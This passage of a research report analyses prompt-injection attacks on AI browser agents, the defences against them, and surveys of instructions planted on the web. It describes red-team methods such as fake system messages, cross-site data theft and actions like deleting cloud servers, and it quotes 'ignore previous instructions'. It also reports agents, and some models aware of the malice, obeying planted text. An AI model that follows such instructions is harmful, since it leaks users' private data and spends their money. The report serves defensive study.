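Few websites are likely to have such a list. Zingrillo and colleagues built a crawler that writes the lists automatically, which included every necessary operation for 18 of 25 tasks on one benchmark and 18 of 26 on another. Someone would still have to review the lists and update them whenever a site changed. Site owners could do this better, but those who earn money from ads may prefer human visitors.

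Even a perfect list wouldn't solve every problem from the shopping tests. If the browser sends the shop only product numbers at checkout, the request doesn't contain the total price, so COBRA would have to read it from the screen. There, it can't reliably distinguish the shop's price from a false one in an advertisement or a review.

### What released browsers do

Google uses some of these ideas in Chrome, but the model that plans the agent's actions still reads web pages. In the design Parker describes, a separate component that never receives web content decides which sites are relevant to the task. The agent may read some of these sites and click and type on others. If a page contains a frame from an unrelated site, such as an advertisement, the model doesn't receive the frame. The browser also stops the model from making up web addresses, because an address can carry private data to whoever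 owns the site.

These limits could have kept the hijacked Comet agent out of Gmail, but they are coarser than FIDES's labels. To pay the invoice, the agent needs access to both the inbox and the bank, and planted text could try to misuse either. Google's first version was also simpler and tracked only the sites where the agent may act. In early 2026 Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the conditions for stealing data across sites still existed in Chrome with Gemini, if an attacker could first hijack the agent.

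A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the agent proposes. Google Cloud describes it as partly inspired by CaMeL. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, and it rejects actions that don't serve the user's goal. After repeated rejections, the agent can hand control back to the user. The critic is much like the check that Shapira and colleagues suggested, and it has the same weakness. If the user asked the agent to pay an invoice, the critic has no obvious reason to reject a false account number. It is also a language model, so its approval isn't a guarantee. Parker gives no attack success rates for any of these measures.

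OpenAI's logged-out mode keeps an agent out of the user's accounts. When a task needs a login, OpenAI recommends giving the agent access only to the sites involved.

Lockdown Mode goes further by letting ChatGPT read only stored copies of web pages, so it can't leak data by requesting an attacker's page. A planted instruction in a stored copy could still distort ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the mode as an optional setting for people at high risk, such as executives and security teams. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June.

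The setting also turns off file downloads, live connections to other services and Agent Mode. That makes it good protection for someone discussing confidential documents with ChatGPT, but no help to someone who wants to use a web agent.

### Do users read the confirmations?

Chrome's agent uses a fixed list to identify banking and medical sites, and asks the user before visiting them. It also tries to pause before a purchase, a payment or a message, but this depends partly on a model classifying the action as important. Atlas asks before similar actions, and OpenAI advises users to check both the action and the information the agent is about to share.

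There is little direct evidence on how well this works. Neither company reports how often users catch a harmful action at this point. Costa and colleagues warn of, but don't measure, "confirmation fatigue", where people stop paying attention after too many prompts. The DECEPTICON results aren't encouraging, since people fell for many of the dark patterns even when they were doing the tasks themselves.

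Because attacks are rare, users also have little reason to read confirmation requests carefully. If one request in 1,000 is for a harmful action, a user who approves everything without looking will be right 999 times. Having the agent ask less often would help, but only if it can tell which actions need confirmation.

The usefulness of a confirmation prompt also depends on what it shows the user. Someone waiting for an out-of-office reply will probably notice a prompt that reads "Send resignation letter to chief executive?" But a user approving an invoice payment can't tell whether the account number is false without something to compare it with, so the prompt would be much more useful if it also warned that the supplier had previously used a different account.

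### The argument that prompt injection can't be fully solved

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C reached a similar conclusion for the NCSC two weeks earlier and gave a fuller argument:

1. A language model only predicts what comes next, and has no built-in boundary between instructions and outside text.
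2. Databases do treat commands and data differently, which is why programmers could fix SQL injection.
3. Detectors, training and markers around outside text try to add a boundary that the model lacks. They make attacks less likely to work, but attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.
4. An agent can do things that the author of a web page can't, so an attack that gets through can cause real harm.

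He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection, and should treat it as a permanent risk.

The first premise fairly describes current models, though somebody could invent a different kind. *The Attacker Moves Second* supports the third premise, since it broke most of the defences it tested. The argument is weaker when it moves from the lack of a built-in boundary to the claim that the problem can't be solved. Training could in principle make failures so rare that they hardly matter, even if nobody could prove the model safe. The argument therefore gives good reason not to expect guarantees from a model, but less reason to think that attack success rates can't become very low.

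The guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES come from the program around the model, so their supporters can accept everything David C says about language models. Even if a planted instruction fools the quarantined model every time, it cannot add a payment to the plan. David C largely agrees with this approach and points developers to CaMeL as an early example of security through design. Models still fall for prompt injection, but developers can rule out some of its consequences.

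Such limits also reduce what the agent can do for its user. David C mentions a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that reads someone's text has only that person's privileges. An agent that had read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't pay an invoice from the user's account. According to the news site The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

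CaMeL, FIDES and COBRA are less drastic, but agents that use them still fail at many tasks. In the most recent comparison, Zingrillo and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 up to five attempts at each of 361 desktop and browser tasks. The agents completed 51.0% of the tasks without protection and 38.8% with COBRA, about a quarter fewer.

Better models should recover some of this loss. FIDES completed 41% of AgentDojo's travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, which was better at working with variables whose contents it couldn't see. A better planner helps less when the user wants the agent to do whatever a document or page requires. The right actions depend on what the agent finds along the way in 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, but only 5% of its office tasks.

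Restricting whom an agent can pay is therefore easier to accept for some uses than for others. A company that pays the same 50 suppliers every month could store their account numbers and lose very little by blocking payments to anyone else. A traveller who wants an agent to find and book a guesthouse on unfamiliar websites can't list the payees in advance, so the restriction would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

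## Tests of released browsers and attacks found on the open web

How much convenience a user should give up for safety depends partly on how likely an attack is. Researchers have repeatedly hijacked the agents in released browsers, using their own accounts and test pages. Those tests show what a capable attacker could do, but they don't measure real criminal activity. Searches of the open web have found thousands of planted instructions, but very few of them are meant to steal anything.

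### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

Roesner and Kohlbrenner studied what a browser would still prevent after a malicious page had taken control of its agent. They built small test websites on two domains and used the latest stable version of each product on a Mac. When an agent refused a request, they repeated it at least three times in new chats.

To steal data from another site, a hijacked agent has to read that site's content and then put it somewhere the attacker can collect it. The products differed a lot in whether they could do this:

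| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks | Obeys the page when the user tells it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | After switching to Agent Mode | After switching to Agent Mode |
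| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

For the last column, the researchers asked each agent in the user prompt to take any action the page specified. Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini still refused.

The full attack worked only on Atlas in Agent Mode. The agent summarised a page that had another site embedded in it, then typed the summary into a form that automatically submitted it to the attacker. The attack also worked in reverse, with the embedded frame stealing from the page around it, as a malicious advertiser could.

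Claude for Chrome can run its own JavaScript on any page, which is unusual. Roesner and Kohlbrenner got it to alter a page using instructions in a frame from another site, but the user had to confirm the action even though they had turned on the setting that lets Claude act without asking.

OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. That is fair, because the planted instruction was simplified and the study didn't measure how often Atlas would obey instructions on a stranger's page. But the study tested what the browser would stop once the agent had obeyed, and Atlas didn't stop the theft. OpenAI's own resignation-email demonstration had already shown that an Atlas agent could obey planted text.

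Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed the findings with the researchers, while Anthropic and Firefox didn't reply. The paper lists Perplexity among those that hadn't replied, but according to a news item from the University of Washington, where both researchers work, Perplexity declined the report. The researchers are academics, not security vendors, but gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, helped fund the work.

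Their paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's question-and-answer page for the public is milder. It advises caution, especially with Claude for Chrome, and describes Brave, Edge and Firefox as safer but more limited.

This weakness may be repairable without removing the agent's abilities. Wang and colleagues added a mechanism called SOPGuard to BrowserOS, the open-source browser whose agent had leaked data in their tests. SOPGuard applies the same-origin policy to the agent itself. It eliminated every violation on their own benchmark, added 2% to 6% to the running time, and didn't significantly change how well the agent did ordinary tasks. BrowserOS wasn't one of the seven products in the Washington study.

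### Comet before its release, and browsers without names

Perplexity paid Trail of Bits to attack Comet before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes five attacks that worked in April 2025. In each, a user logged in to Gmail asked Comet to summarise a page the attacker controlled, and Comet sent the user's emails to the attacker's server.

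The pages disguised the attacker's instructions as directions for summarising, a security check, a message from the system, or a message from the user. Combining these disguises often made an attack more effective.

One of the fake system messages contained three accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the agent recognised the message as fraudulent and ignored it. Because such a small change can determine whether an attack works, a few failed attempts are poor evidence that a browser is safe.

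Perplexity's security lead says the audit helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. But a few months later, the Reddit comment in Brave's disclosure (Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*) got the released version to read Gmail, again after a request for a summary. Perplexity had probably blocked the audit's attacks without removing the weakness they relied on.

In January 2026 Trail of Bits published attacks on several browsers without naming them, because the vendors had declined to coordinate on disclosure. Users therefore can't tell which products had these flaws or whether anyone has fixed them. The attacker needed only to send a message or to get the user to open a page or file:

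- **A message on Instagram.** When the user asked for a summary of the latest message, the agent collected names of contacts or pieces of other conversations and sent them to the attacker.
- **A search for restaurants.** The agent searched for places nearby, worked out the user's city from the results and revealed it to the attacker.
- **A silent login.** The agent logged the user in to an account that belonged to the attacker. The user might then have entered private information there, believing the account was their own.

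Trail of Bits also found that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium, the open-source code that Chrome is built on, that are weeks or months behind on security updates. An attacker who controls the agent could send it to a page that exploits a flaw the missing updates would have fixed.

These attacks resemble ones that browser makers learned to block decades ago, in which a malicious site runs code on another site or sends it requests in the user's name. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* examines the resemblance more systematically, listing 20 attacks, including scams originally designed for people, and reports carrying out 18 of them. Ten known web threats reappeared, often stronger, once page content could influence an agent. The researchers repeated 14 attacks on four major models from several vendors and found that they worked across models, so switching models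 may not help much.

Trail of Bits proposes a simple rule to limit the damage. The browser would keep a list of every site whose content has entered the chat, and the length of that list would determine what the agent can do:

- With no sites on the list, the agent may send requests anywhere.
- With one site on the list, it may send requests only to that site.
- With two or more, it may send none, because nobody can tell which site influenced the model.

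This rule would have stopped the attacks on Gmail, since the agent had already read the attacker's page. But it would also block useful tasks, such as Parker's example of shopping for ingredients listed on another site. And it wouldn't fully protect the Instagram user, because the agent could send the stolen information through Instagram's own chat.

### Zenity's tests of five products

The security company Zenity presented the most recent tests, including the Rufus demonstration, at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on 5 August 2026. According to SC Media, Zenity's researchers planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts, which a stranger could send or publish. The user's agent then read the instructions while it had access to the user's accounts.

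| Product | What the researchers got the agent to do |
|---|---|
| Comet | Take over a PC; steal every password in a 1Password account and change its master password |
| Atlas | Make private code on GitHub public; have Amazon's shopping assistant change an order |
| Claude for Chrome | Send phishing emails; log in to accounts using one-time codes from the inbox |
| Edge with Copilot | Open a malicious site that ran malware in the background |
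| Chrome with Gemini | Delete cloud servers rented from Amazon |

The takeover of the PC took about five seconds and was possible because Comet could write to files on the computer. Perplexity has since fixed that flaw. Google fixed everything Zenity reported to it and paid a $1,000 reward. The other companies said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, had seen them before or didn't think they were worth fixing. SC Media doesn't break these answers down by company, so it isn't clear which attacks still work.

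Chrome did best. Zenity couldn't get its agent to interfere with local files. Zenity eventually got the agent to open a malicious address, but with difficulty, perhaps partly because Google restricts which addresses the agent may open. Edge did worse than the Washington study might have suggested. Its agent couldn't type or click in early 2026, but Zenity's attack only needed it to open a page. Microsoft may also have given the agent new abilities in the meantime.

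PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*, a summary by another security vendor, adds that approval prompts didn't always stop the attacks. SC Media gives no product versions, success rates or numbers of attempts, and Zenity has a commercial reason to make browser agents look dangerous. But Zenity's demonstrations are still good evidence that serious attacks were possible on all five products in 2026, particularly since Google and Perplexity responded with fixes.

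SC Media reports that OpenAI announced a few weeks before the conference that it was retiring Atlas. The article calls the browser "vulnerability-plagued" but doesn't show that OpenAI retired it for security reasons. It also says Atlas lasted 20 months, which is inconsistent with its release in October 2025. The article doesn't explain what will happen to the agent functions. If OpenAI moves the same agent into another product, some of the weaknesses could move with it, so the results for Atlas may remain relevant.

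### Searching the web for planted instructions

To find out what people have planted on web pages, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of an October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They started with phrases from earlier research and reports, such as "ignore previous instructions", and generated variations until they had 3,963 phrases.

The search produced 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers grouped similar matches, inspected examples in a browser and reviewed the unclear ones one by one. That left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines, for a total of 15,387.

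In the archive, about one page in 124,000 contained one of these instructions. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would therefore raise about 1,240 false alarms for each page it flagged correctly. The instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less popular ones.

Most of these attacks were also crude. Only 54 templates accounted for 95% of the cases, and the most common was an instruction to return random numbers. About 99% of the cases openly directed the model to drop its current task, and few resembled the calm, plausible texts that trained attackers produce.

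People couldn't see 87% of the instructions. About half were in HTTP headers, which are technical information that a server sends with a page. An agent that works from the DOM, the accessibility tree or a screenshot doesn't normally receive these headers, so many of the instructions would probably never reach a browser agent.

The Internet Archive had year-old copies of most of the pages, and 66% of those copies already contained a planted instruction.

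### Pranks, search manipulation and theft

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 15,387 instructions by their apparent aim. Some had more than one aim, so the numbers add up to more than the total:

| Aim | Cases | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's work | 8,894 | Produce random numbers or nonsense |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | Don't use this text for training |
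| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the task and do something else |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | Treat this page as the authority |
| Extract secrets | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

Pranks are hard to count because the study has no category for them. Some of the instructions to write nonsense or tell a story about a unicorn are probably jokes. Others may be attempts by site owners to spoil the data of companies that copy their pages. A more dangerous group of 157 contained commands, such as one to delete a database, that could do damage if an agent had the necessary access and obeyed.

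Search manipulation has a clearer commercial purpose. Of the 1,521 cases, 1,040 promoted content or products, 542 tried to make an AI system cite a particular source, and 48 promoted job applicants to automated screening systems. These instructions could affect a browser agent comparing products, but their main targets seem to be AI search engines.

Attempts to extract secrets made up less than 0.1% of the total. Of these 13 attempts, nine targeted the system's own instructions and four targeted other secrets. None of the study's categories covers payments or purchases. Most of the people planting instructions seem to have automated crawlers in mind, not someone's logged-in browser.

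Malicious instructions may be becoming more common. Khodayari and colleagues cite an analysis in which Google found a 32% increase in Common Crawl data between November 2025 and February 2026. If that rate continued, the number would triple in a year:

1.32^4 ≈ 3.0

But a rate of increase doesn't show how common the attacks were to begin with, and Google's report doesn't estimate that.

They also cite a report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on disguised injections and injections that pages generate dynamically. A search for fixed phrases can easily miss both. It can also miss instructions in other languages or in pictures, and pages that show different content to agents and crawlers. Private emails and calendar invitations, which Zenity used, aren't in the archive. The 15,387 cases are therefore a minimum, and they probably underrepresent the most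 skilful attacks.

### Whether the planted instructions worked

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 different instructions from their collection on 13 models, from families including Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and GPT. They asked each model to summarise the page containing each instruction and supplied the page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs (1.6%).

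| Form of the page | Instruction followed | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Page code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because it removed the clues that an instruction had been in a comment or a hidden part of the page. The low rates for page code and full responses are partly misleading because these inputs were sometimes too long for the model, so it failed before it could follow or reject the instruction.

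Small models followed 4.2% of the injected instructions. The closed models followed them in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%) and pointed out the injection about a quarter of the time. In six runs across all the models, a model recognised the instruction as malicious and obeyed it anyway.

These rates are much lower than those in most laboratory studies, but the instructions here weren't written for the task or the model, and nobody revised them after a failure. The tests also stopped at the summary, so they don't show whether a browser agent would have gone on to click on or pay for anything.

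### Has anyone lost money?

None of these studies documents a user who lost money because an attacker hijacked their browser agent, but none of them looked for victims, so such losses may still have occurred. Khodayari and colleagues examined web pages, and the product tests used the researchers' own accounts or demonstrations. PointGuard AI notes that Zenity's research didn't confirm widespread exploitation.

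If such thefts really are rare, better defences could be part of the reason. The crude instructions on the open web mostly fail, and the attack success rates vendors publish for their own products have fallen. But Zenity got around the defences of all five products in August 2026, so defences can't be the only thing stopping a skilled criminal.

Some thefts could also be going unrecognised. A payment by a hijacked agent comes from the user's own browser and login, so a bank might record it as ordinary fraud or as the customer's mistake. Attacks like WebTrap, which let the agent finish the user's task, would be even harder to notice. A large wave of thefts from users of the same browser would be easier to notice, though.

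Criminals may simply earn more by deceiving people. For an attack planted on a public page, a rough calculation is

victims per visit = share of visitors using a vulnerable agent × chance that the attack works

If one visitor in 1,000 uses such an agent and the attack works 5% of the time, the attacker gets one victim per 20,000 visits. A fake shop that fools one person in 1,000 would get 20 victims from the same number of visits, and its owner wouldn't need to know anything about language models.

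These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how quickly the incentive to attack agents could grow. If one visitor in ten used a vulnerable agent, the same attack would get 100 victims from 20,000 visits, five times as many as the fake shop. An attacker who can identify people with valuable accounts and email them directly might find attacking agents worthwhile much sooner.

The most likely explanation therefore seems to be that browsing agents have few users and attackers have easier targets elsewhere, though some thefts may also go unrecognised. To test this, banks and browser companies would have to record whether an agent was in control when money left an account, and keep enough of the agent's history to show which page or message it had followed.
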